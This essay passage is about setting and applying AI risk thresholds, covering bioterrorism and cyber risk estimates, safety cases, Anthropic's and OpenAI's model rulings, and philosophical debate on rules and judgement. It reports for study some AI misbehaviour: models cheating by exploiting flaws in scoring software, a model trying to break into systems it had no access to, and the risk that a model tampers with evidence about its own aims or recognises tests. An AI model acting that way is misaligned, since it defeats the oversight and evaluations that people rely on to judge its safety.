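*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, bases its risk estimate on past cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. The report's abstract on GovAI's website gives lower figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths.

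If we assume that the risk rises in proportion to the number of capable graduates, we can work backwards from these estimates to a threshold. A limit of 0.1 points would allow AI to make just over one more graduate in 100 capable on the first set of figures, or two in 100 on the second. A trial with a few dozen people could not detect an effect of either size. A company that derived such a threshold would have to run a much bigger trial, find another sign of danger or treat any visible help as too much.

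The increases in the two studies, 0.85 and 1.2 points, look similar, but they only weakly confirm each other. GovAI's report counts only epidemics started by lone attackers, while the survey counts all human-caused epidemics, and both rely on expert opinion.

### Bayesian networks

Multiplying probabilities along a chain can also give the wrong answer because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from security tools. Someone who estimates the probability of each skill separately and multiplies the two will underestimate the chance that a model has both.

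*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes handling this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which influence which. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

A small invented network has three nodes. The first is whether a new AI model is strong at programming in general, which has a probability of 30%. Arrows lead from it to two others, whether the model can write working malware and whether it can hide malware. If the model is strong, it has an 80% chance of each ability, and if not, a 10% chance of each. The overall chance of either ability is 31%, and multiplying 31% by 31% gives just under 10% for having both. The network gives twice as much:

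0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.199

New evidence also changes the network's estimates. If a test shows that the model can write malware, the chance that it is strong at programming rises from 30% to 77%, and the chance that it can hide malware rises from 31% to 64%, before anyone tests for that. A company could use this to decide what to test next, or to see which capability, if it improved unexpectedly, would bring the model closest to a limit.

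The paper illustrates the approach with phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Its sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. To inform the nodes, it collects evidence on how convincing AI's messages are, how well AI picks targets, how much of an attack AI can automate and how many attacks take place. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. An industry group counted about 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.

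Turning such findings into probabilities takes more judgement. A count of attacks can't show how much of the increase AI caused, and the paper warns that security companies may exaggerate a threat to sell their products. When data are scarce, experts have to estimate the probabilities, and their estimates are weighted by how confident they are. The probability tables also grow quickly, since a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, most of which will never have occurred.

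The paper presents the networks as a way to combine evidence and make assumptions visible, and doesn't propose a definitive threshold. A network corrects an error in the arithmetic of a simple chain, but someone still has to supply the limit and many of the inputs.

### Choosing the baseline

The calculation also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether a model passes. The worked example used a world without AI help. Suppose a company's new model would let 20% of beginners grow the agent. The total risk would be 0.2% a year, 0.15 points more than without AI, so the model fails. But if a rival has already released a model that lets 14% of beginners grow the agent and gives the same help with planning, the risk is already 0.14% a year. Against that baseline, the new model adds only 0.06 points, so it passes with the same test results.

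Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense because a company deciding on its own needs to know what difference its decision will make. If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects few people and deprives honest users of its benefits.

Critics object mainly to what happens when everyone reasons this way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that the gradual build-up described earlier can make intolerable risks seem normal. Anterola and colleagues observe that OpenAI's use of marginal risk makes its risk assessment depend on other developers' behaviour. They worry that differences between companies' policies could lead to a race to the bottom in safety, since one company's precautions achieve less if its rivals don't take similar ones.

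The problem gets worse if companies also count models that they expect rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For example, two companies might be about to release identical models, each of which would let 20% of beginners grow the agent. Each assumes that the other will go ahead and correctly calculates that its own release would add nothing. Together they add 0.15 points, more than either would have allowed itself if it were the only one releasing a model.

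Both calculations are correct, so better estimates wouldn't solve this problem. Marginal risk can be used to judge whether one company's restraint alone would help, but not whether the total risk is acceptable. A regulator could cap the total risk as well as the amount each model adds. It would then have to decide how to divide the permitted risk among companies, including whether the first to release a model may use most of it. No single company can enforce a cap on the total, which is one reason Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem.

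### Remaining risk and missing routes

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, but it gives only the writers' own views. Like the outside graders discussed earlier, they complain that companies don't state how much risk they accept. They also say that no company had a process for estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards. They used the 2023 version of OpenAI's policy, and several of the companies' policies have changed since the review.

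They want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, how often their tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and the remaining risk they are willing to accept. Each number should come with an explanation. A guess is acceptable if the company shows how uncertain it is and updates the guess. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

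Companies usually list the routes to harm they can foresee and guard against those, which in effect treats the risk from every other route as negligible. When Collman and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company thought nobody understood the capability well enough. They reply that a company could justify leaving out a danger by arguing that its risk is below some figure, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the danger.

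In the worked example, suppose that routes missing from the table would add as much risk as the one listed. The listed route may then use only half of the 0.1 points, so the threshold falls from 15% to 10%, which is what beginners manage without help. A company can leave a margin for missing routes, but it can't calculate how large it should be because it hasn't identified those routes.

There may also be no single minimum capability. Collman and colleagues suggest that an AI could enable people to engineer a pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology, an ability to learn any skill, or very good long-term planning and delegation. A model could stay below a threshold for the first and still be dangerous because of the second. The company would need a threshold for each capability, and their combined risk would have to stay within the same limit.

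Yet Collman and colleagues also say that the danger should be clear without a detailed formal assessment. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's level of understanding. This is consistent with asking companies for numbers. If the limit is 1% and someone estimates the risk at 60%, the estimate could be ten times too high and the risk would still be 6%. A detailed calculation matters most when the estimate is close to the limit.

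But that reasoning persuades only people who already accept an estimate far above the limit. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% can't settle the matter so easily, because a threefold error would change the verdict. The essay predicts that the companies' more optimistic beliefs would prove poorly justified if they published them, which is plausible but untested. Publishing the numbers would at least show which beliefs the two sides disagree about.

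### Unverified estimates

Anyone who did calculate the remaining risk would have trouble showing that the answer was right. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that a model of flood risk can be compared with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that matter most here have never happened. Cybersecurity has more incidents to study, but reports often disagree about the damage and don't record whether the attackers used AI.

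Even the baseline is becoming harder to measure, because as attackers come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with. Researchers may then be able to estimate what AI adds only by recruiting people and giving some of them access to a model. Such trials can test one step of a chain, like growing the agent in the worked example, but not how many groups would attempt an attack or whether a release would succeed.

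Risk models also tend to describe one moment, although defenders fix weaknesses and attackers change tactics. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop in which attackers and defenders respond to each other. Modellers can add time steps, but each addition requires more estimates, and few experts understand both the danger and AI well enough to supply them. Some researchers have used language models instead of experts, which is inexpensive but partly circular when the estimates concern the danger of language models.

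Risk models cover only some of the routes to harm, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of the models' estimates may be lower bounds. That is a serious weakness when setting a threshold, because a regulator needs to know how high the risk could be, but it matters less when choosing between safeguards. In the worked example, halving the chance of getting the materials halves the risk from that route, whether one group attempts an attack or 20 do. So a company could have good reason to support screening by suppliers even if it did not know whether the threshold should be 15% or 55%.

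Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them. If the models give different estimates of total risk but rank the safeguards in the same order, the shared ranking is still useful. If one model gives a very different threshold, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the models leave out the same routes to harm or rely on the same few experts.

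### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues' advice that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them fits this state of knowledge. For now, companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They may also compare their risk estimates directly with the risk threshold, as one consideration among several. They would give the estimates more weight as these become more reliable.

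Their main reason is that the risk is hard to estimate. Researchers have few incidents to learn from and poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about possible attackers, so neither alone could fill in the table in the worked example.

Koessler and colleagues still want companies to set risk thresholds now. A company that names its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, once the model is finished, that the estimated risk is acceptable. But the company then has more reason to produce a low estimate. In the worked example, it could get a failing model through by assuming three groups instead of five. They suggest having different people estimate each step, so that nobody can easily steer the total, and involving outside assessors. Regulators could also check the estimates or make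 their own.

An estimate can affect a decision without settling it. If the estimate exceeds the limit, for example, the company might have to run more thorough tests. It might also have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to block the release.

Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given its own risk estimates, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. The second exception is very broad, because there are currently nearly always good reasons to distrust such estimates. It would be safer if the company had to publish the estimate, say which input it doubted, and explain why the true risk was more likely to be below the estimate than above it.

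## How is it decided that a model has crossed a threshold?

A company that has an exact threshold still has to decide whether a model has crossed it. In the worked example, a model needs stronger safeguards if more than 15% of beginners can grow the agent with its help. No trial can include every beginner or every way of using the model, and testing has to end at some point. Developers publish reports on their major models explaining how they reached a verdict, and in several of these reports they openly acknowledge how much the evidence left unresolved.

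### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stronger set of safeguards than any of its earlier models had. These include more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model, and classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to get or use weapons of mass destruction.

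Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers also reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. But a model can be much better than a harmless one and still be harmless, and Anthropic had not finished evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model.

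Anthropic explained that, under its policy, the higher safeguards apply both to a model that reaches the threshold and to one that the company has not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to leave the safeguards off. Anthropic couldn't determine this for Opus 4, so it applied Level 3 and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It did rule out the need for the stricter Level 4.

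Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them, and it expected its first version to have faults. The drawbacks were fairly small too, since the classifiers added a moderate amount of computation and blocked some innocent questions. A company might read "sufficiently far below" less strictly if the safeguards drove away half its customers.

### How much evidence is enough

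The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that data alone can't settle how much evidence is enough. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought we should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how high a probability the atomic bomb's designers had required that the first explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

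A company that rules on a threshold can make two mistakes. It can apply safeguards to a harmless model, at a cost F, or leave them off a dangerous one, at a cost M. If p is the chance that the model is over the threshold, and the safeguards work, the reasoning behind the break-even risk shows that they are worth applying when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the company should apply the safeguards when the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad, the company should leave them off only when it is more than 99% sure that the model is below the threshold.

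The burden of proof can decide a case by itself. In the laboratory trial described earlier, eleven of forty people succeeded with the model's help and seven of forty succeeded without it. The difference is ten percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +28 points. The company could draw either of two conclusions from this result without making a statistical error. If it presumes that the model is harmless, it will conclude that the trial found no significant effect. If it presumes that the model is dangerous until someone shows that it adds less than five points, it will conclude that the model needs safeguards.

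Meeting a strict burden of proof takes a large trial. Suppose that 10% of beginners succeed unaided and that the model gives no help. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the model raises the success rate by less than five percentage points, the company would need roughly 450 people in each group. Few companies will run a trial of that size for every model, so under this rule they would put safeguards on many harmless ones. That may well be the right policy for biological weapons, but it would be a poor one for a danger whose safeguards get in the way of thousands of doctors.

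Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this objection, and argued that a scientist who reports a 20% probability has accepted that the evidence supports 20%, and still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to accept that. I think Rudner is right, but Jeffrey's division of labour would still be useful in a company. If the testers report a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the executives have to explain why they can tolerate that risk, which they could avoid doing if the testers reported only that the model passed.

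A safety margin builds the burden of proof into the threshold by lowering the level at which the company acts. In the worked example, the company might act when 12% of beginners succeed instead of 15%. The margin has to cover errors in the test, any progress before the next test, and the tricks that users will discover after release. Its size also depends on F and M, since a wider margin means more false alarms and fewer missed dangers.

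### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Many of Anthropic's tests are easier than the dangerous tasks they stand in for. A model that can't answer questions about viruses can't design a new virus, so failing the test rules out that danger. Passing shows only that the model can answer the questions. Once a model passes all the easy tests, and nobody has a test hard enough to demonstrate the danger itself, the results can't establish whether the model is dangerous.

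Anthropic was close to this position with Claude Opus 4.5 and closer still with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 repeats a warning from the Opus 4.5 card that confidently ruling out the next thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". Models were passing the tests, and Anthropic did not know how to measure parts of the thresholds. It also admitted that it had a limited understanding of who might attempt a biological attack and how a model's abilities would translate into real risk, partly because it lacks access to some of the relevant information.

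On a difficult set of virology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 48%, while experts averaged 22%. It was also the first Anthropic model to pass the lower bar on all six computational biology tasks. Anthropic gave more weight to trials with people. In one trial, experts with doctorates tried to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, and those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned if the average had been below 1.8, but it was higher, so Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher biological threshold.

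In earlier rounds, the threshold for concern was 4.5 errors. Anthropic lowered it to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought the new figure better represented the obstacles people face when they try a protocol in a laboratory. The change didn't affect this verdict, since 6.6 is above both figures, but a later model whose users averaged three errors would cause concern only under the old threshold. The trial is also an unreliable measure of progress, because people using Opus 4.5 made fewer errors (5.6) but had four days for the task instead of three.

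It was harder to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The model had passed most of the automated tests. In one, it sped up a piece of code 427-fold, well over the 300-fold that Anthropic treats as equal to 40 hours of expert work. It used an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), and its result was more than twice as good as with the standard scaffold. A safety margin would have to allow for users finding improvements of that size.

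Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week's work even with help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

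METR reviewed this evidence externally, with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly said that the threshold was unmet. METR also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, since employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. Staff read at the start of the survey that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see".

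METR's most serious complaint about the survey was that the lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. By Rudner's reasoning, this is far too coarse. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, but someone who ticks "unlikely" could mean 2% or 45%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in their own figure.

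METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Nobody had those months of experience on the day of release, so Anthropic hadn't adequately justified its decision at the time, though the decision was probably right. The blogger thezvi came to a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought that the model could be released under Level 3 but that the system for deciding this had broken down, and added that every other company's system was worse.

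Anthropic described the model as being in a "gray zone" for AI research and, as a precaution, promised a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Such a report was the main extra requirement that crossing the threshold would have brought. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised one for every more capable model to avoid depending on subjective rulings of this kind. Taking the precaution despite the doubt is sensible when it requires little effort. For biological weapons, however, Anthropic kept to Level 3 while conceding that it could rule out the higher threshold less clearly than it would like. This is hard to reconcile with the rule it had applied to Opus 4, which treated doubt as a reason to add safeguards.

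The evidence was also weaker because Anthropic's engineers, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the software that ran its tests and to analyse the results. The company thought the danger was small because it had found no sign that the model had harmful aims of its own. But a model with such aims could tamper with the evidence about them, so outsiders would need to repeat at least some of the tests without its help.

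### Claude Opus 5.5 and the speed of research

METR also objected to the threshold itself, because AI could speed up research enormously without completely replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic's newer threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, covers that case. The company found no sustained doubling for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

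To reach a finding like this, a company has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Staff impressions aren't much help. In the survey on Opus 4.6, employees' estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which is already a doubling. METR's trials with programmers have led it to doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.

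Even an accurate measure of individual productivity isn't enough to work out how fast research is going. Suppose half the time in a project goes on people's work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles the speed of people's work, the project takes three quarters as long, so research goes only a third faster.

"Sustained" needs interpreting too, since a burst of progress might last a month and then fade. Two months later, METR estimated that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If such an estimate were 1.9, plus or minus 0.3, the true figure could easily be above two. A company that had to show it was clearly below two would have to act as if it had crossed the threshold.

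### When a model cheats on the test

Sometimes testers can't settle on a single result. METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

Suppose a model has to write a fast program and instead exploits a flaw in the software that measures the speed. A tester could reasonably record a failure, because the model hasn't done the task. But the model might have done the task honestly if the flaw hadn't been there, in which case a failure would understate its ability. A success could overstate its ability, because finding a loophole in a long task doesn't show that the model can do weeks of work. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours of work, whether the model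 crossed it would depend on how testers scored such cases.

Whether to count runs in which the model cheated depends on the danger the threshold covers. For a threshold about automating research, honest work is what matters. For one about escaping human control, skill at finding loopholes in tests is itself worrying, so discarding the cheating runs would remove some of the most relevant evidence.

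### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this assessment on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion.

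Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI took precautions because it wasn't yet sure whether Astra had crossed the threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for risky actions during training and testing.

On 1 September, OpenAI ruled that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests it had run on the model. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models turn known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. So it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown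 flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI judged that a model able to break into these could break into others like them. The inference is reasonable, and Rudner's argument also supports accepting it on limited evidence, because a mistake would only have delayed a useful model and inconvenienced some security researchers. OpenAI would have needed far more evidence to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold, because a model that fails against two systems might succeed against a third.

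OpenAI then had to decide whether Astra was safe enough to release. It believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gave no figure for the risk that remained. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only defence, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts. OpenAI also relies on other defences, including classifiers and limits on who may use the most advanced abilities, so the real chance should be much lower, though how much lower is a matter of judgement.

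OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to access. The tests involved very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra would not attack such systems, unless it could recognise that it was being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's later guidelines advise developers to track whether their models recognise tests.

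### Safety cases

A test result needs to be backed by reasons to trust it. Engineers in other dangerous industries give those reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer then has to show that the system is safe enough, even if no test has found a danger.

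A safety case for a model like Opus 4 might begin with the claim that releasing it will not significantly help beginners make a biological weapon. The developer would break this down into three smaller claims: that the classifiers block almost all dangerous requests, that attackers can't reliably get round them, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without them. As evidence for the second claim, the developer could describe how many experts tried to get round the classifiers and what they found.

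It would also have to explain why that evidence supports the claim. Anthropic's outside testers found a small number of methods that might have worked against Opus 4's safeguards, and the company found ways to fix them. A critic could argue that this shows there are more to find. The developer might answer that finding each one took experts a great deal of effort, and that some of these methods degrade the model so much that it would be of little use to a terrorist. Setting out the argument this way at least lets both sides see that they disagree about how skilled and patient attackers are.

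*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might make: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the AI can be trusted not to cause one although it could, and that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. The rulings on Opus 4.6 relied on the first argument, inability. OpenAI had to give up that argument for Astra and rely on controls and the model's good behaviour. These are harder to test because an attacker, or the model itself, may be trying to defeat the test.

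These arguments are not proofs. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible". It still thought that a safety case should be clear enough to check, and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. A full safety case could be hundreds of pages long.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for developers to be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. Unlike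 last year's evidence about an aircraft valve, which an engineer can reuse, last year's evidence about an AI model may not apply to its successor, because the older model may have lacked the ability that makes the new one dangerous.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

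Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI have so far fallen short of established practice in safety engineering. Developers could close some of that gap quickly by learning from other industries how to organise an argument and have someone challenge it. Anthropic already has an internal team that criticises the testers' report before the chief executive and the official in charge of its safety policy decide. These practices won't supply evidence about abilities that no earlier model had, and a reader who finds a safety case 95% convincing still has to decide whether that is enough.

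## Can general principles replace judgement?

So far, people have relied on judgement at every stage, including when they chose how much risk to accept, filled in the risk model and ruled that Astra had reached Critical. As the field matures, better rules may gradually make judgement unnecessary. Several philosophers think no set of rules could do that, because applying a rule already takes judgement or because good conduct is too varied to write down. Others reply that judgement without principles is unreliable and hard to check. Most of these arguments are about morality in general, so applying them to a threshold takes some care.

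### Precision suited to the subject

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle warns that ethics can't be exact because its generalisations have exceptions. Courage, for example, is usually good for people, but it has destroyed some. He says an educated person therefore looks only for as much precision as the subject allows, and doesn't demand proofs from a public speaker or accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. Later in the *Ethics*, he describes practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in particular circumstances. This ability takes experience, so a young person can be a good mathematician without yet being wise.

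Aristotle says that premises which hold only for the most part lead to conclusions that also hold only for the most part. This limits how exact a derived threshold can be, but doesn't rule out deriving one. In the worked example about biological attacks, the threshold ranged from 55% of beginners down to no help at all, depending on the number of groups, which is unknown. A company that derived a threshold of 15.3% from such premises would be claiming far more precision than it had.

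Aristotle adds later in *Book 1* that precision should also suit the purpose. A carpenter needs a right angle only as accurate as his work requires. A lawmaker may need a figure more exact than the reasons for it, because developers have to know whether the law covers them.

Aristotle advised seeking only as much precision as a subject allows, but it is hard to know how much that is. American nuclear officials couldn't calculate the probability of a reactor accident in the 1950s, but by 1975 engineers could estimate it roughly. Anyone who had used Aristotle's advice to dismiss numerical limits in the 1950s would have wrongly concluded that the subject didn't allow such estimates, when the science wasn't yet advanced enough to make them.

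### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant argues in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), that people cannot rely on rules alone. To use a rule, a person has to decide whether the case at hand falls under it. If that decision always required a second rule, the person would need a third rule to apply the second, and so on without end. People do manage to apply rules, so at some point they must decide without one, an ability Kant calls judgement.

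Suppose a company requires safeguards for any model that gives novices meaningful help, and someone asks whether a second-year biology student is a novice. The company could define a novice as someone who has spent less than 100 hours in a laboratory. Someone would then have to decide whether a summer job in a brewery counts as laboratory work. The company could add a rule about breweries, but another unforeseen case would soon come up.

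Kant thought that judgement "can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A doctor or a judge may know the rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them because they lack talent or practice. He thought examples sharpen judgement but also weaken people's grasp of the general rule, because few examples fit it perfectly. New assessors at an AI company could therefore learn from past rulings, such as those on Claude Opus 4 and Astra, but they would also have to understand the threshold's purpose, since the next model may resemble neither.

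The regress proves that applying a threshold takes some judgement, but it doesn't show how much. People applying a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations have little to decide beyond which computations count as training, whereas a threshold that relies on the word "meaningful" leaves them to decide almost everything.

It also doesn't prove that nobody can derive a threshold, because deriving a rule and applying it are different tasks. The short derivation near the start went from general statements to a general rule about models that pass test T. Someone then has to judge whether a particular model has passed. We can likewise derive the formula for the area of a circle, even though someone has to judge whether a garden pond is round enough to use it. Kant made an exception for mathematics, which can specify in advance the cases that its rules cover.

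A computer can compare a success rate of 16% with a threshold of 15% and lock the model automatically, but people must first decide who counts as a beginner and what counts as success. Automation therefore does not escape the regress. It does make people judge earlier, which can be an advantage because they then decide before they know which model will fail.

### Conduct that nobody can write down as a code

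The philosopher John McDowell goes further than Kant in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argues that nobody can codify good conduct as rules that always give the right answer when applied mechanically. In his example, a kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but must also notice when someone's rights matter more and sparing another person's feelings would be wrong. Such considerations can combine in too many ways for anyone to rank them in advance. However carefully someone wrote the rules, following them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, even to the person who wrote them.

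McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that a person who follows no rule can't be consistent. A pupil who has been adding 2 each time reaches 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. Nothing he wrote earlier excluded this. McDowell concludes that people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what is similar to what, not because a rule operates mechanically in their minds. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, an ethical judgement isn't irrational merely because it does too.

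McDowell can therefore allow that hard cases have right answers. Two assessors might run out of arguments and still disagree about whether a model that takes over a browser and an operating system can attack "many" critical systems. On his view, one of them may still be right. They can go on reasoning by describing the case in a new way or recalling what the concept is for, although neither compels agreement as a proof does.

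The example of the pupil answers an objection to judgement without a code, but it doesn't show that ethics is impossible to codify. It applies equally to "add 2", which has a perfectly good rule, and McDowell grants that each step in the series can be explained as a deduction from that rule. His belief that no code is possible rests on the experience of seeing rules fail. Particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles, add that brilliant philosophers have searched for true principles throughout history without finding any that win wide agreement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains. This is weak evidence, because people disagree about particular cases too.

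McDowell is also writing about a whole moral outlook, whereas a threshold covers a much narrower question. Traffic lights work well even though nobody could write a complete code for good driving. They do so partly because drivers know when to make an exception, such as moving aside for an ambulance. An AI company might similarly find that a model over its threshold could help design a vaccine during an epidemic. The company could write an exception for emergencies, but someone would still have to judge whether a situation was an emergency.

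McDowell denies that good judgement always consists of weighing reasons. In his view, a courageous person who sees that he must stay doesn't weigh the danger against his duty. The danger is "silenced", meaning that it no longer counts as a reason to run away. Similarly, an engineer who learns that a bridge is about to collapse probably closes it without weighing traffic delays against deaths. In the break-even formula, by contrast, the benefit always counts for something. McDowell's account suits obvious dangers better than small probabilities, because nobody could release anything if a one-in-a-billion risk silenced every benefit.

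### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, objects to principles on different grounds. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he accepts holism about reasons, the view that a fact which is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour is normally a reason to make it. The humour may be no reason if the remark is also offensive, and an especially good reason if everyone is too gloomy.

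It is usually good for an AI company to publish the details of a safety test, because outsiders can then check the test, but it is bad if those details would teach an attacker a missing step. A scorecard that gave openness a fixed number of points would get one of these cases wrong.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles, reply that reasons may change sides in a regular way that a rule can capture. For example, let x be 1 if the company publishes the details and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be 1 if they would help an attacker and 0 if they wouldn't. With invented points, a better scorecard is

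score = 2x − 5xh

A single formula can add two points for publishing when the details are harmless and subtract three when they are dangerous. So holism, the view that the same consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another, is an objection to simple checklists, but it doesn't rule out principles.

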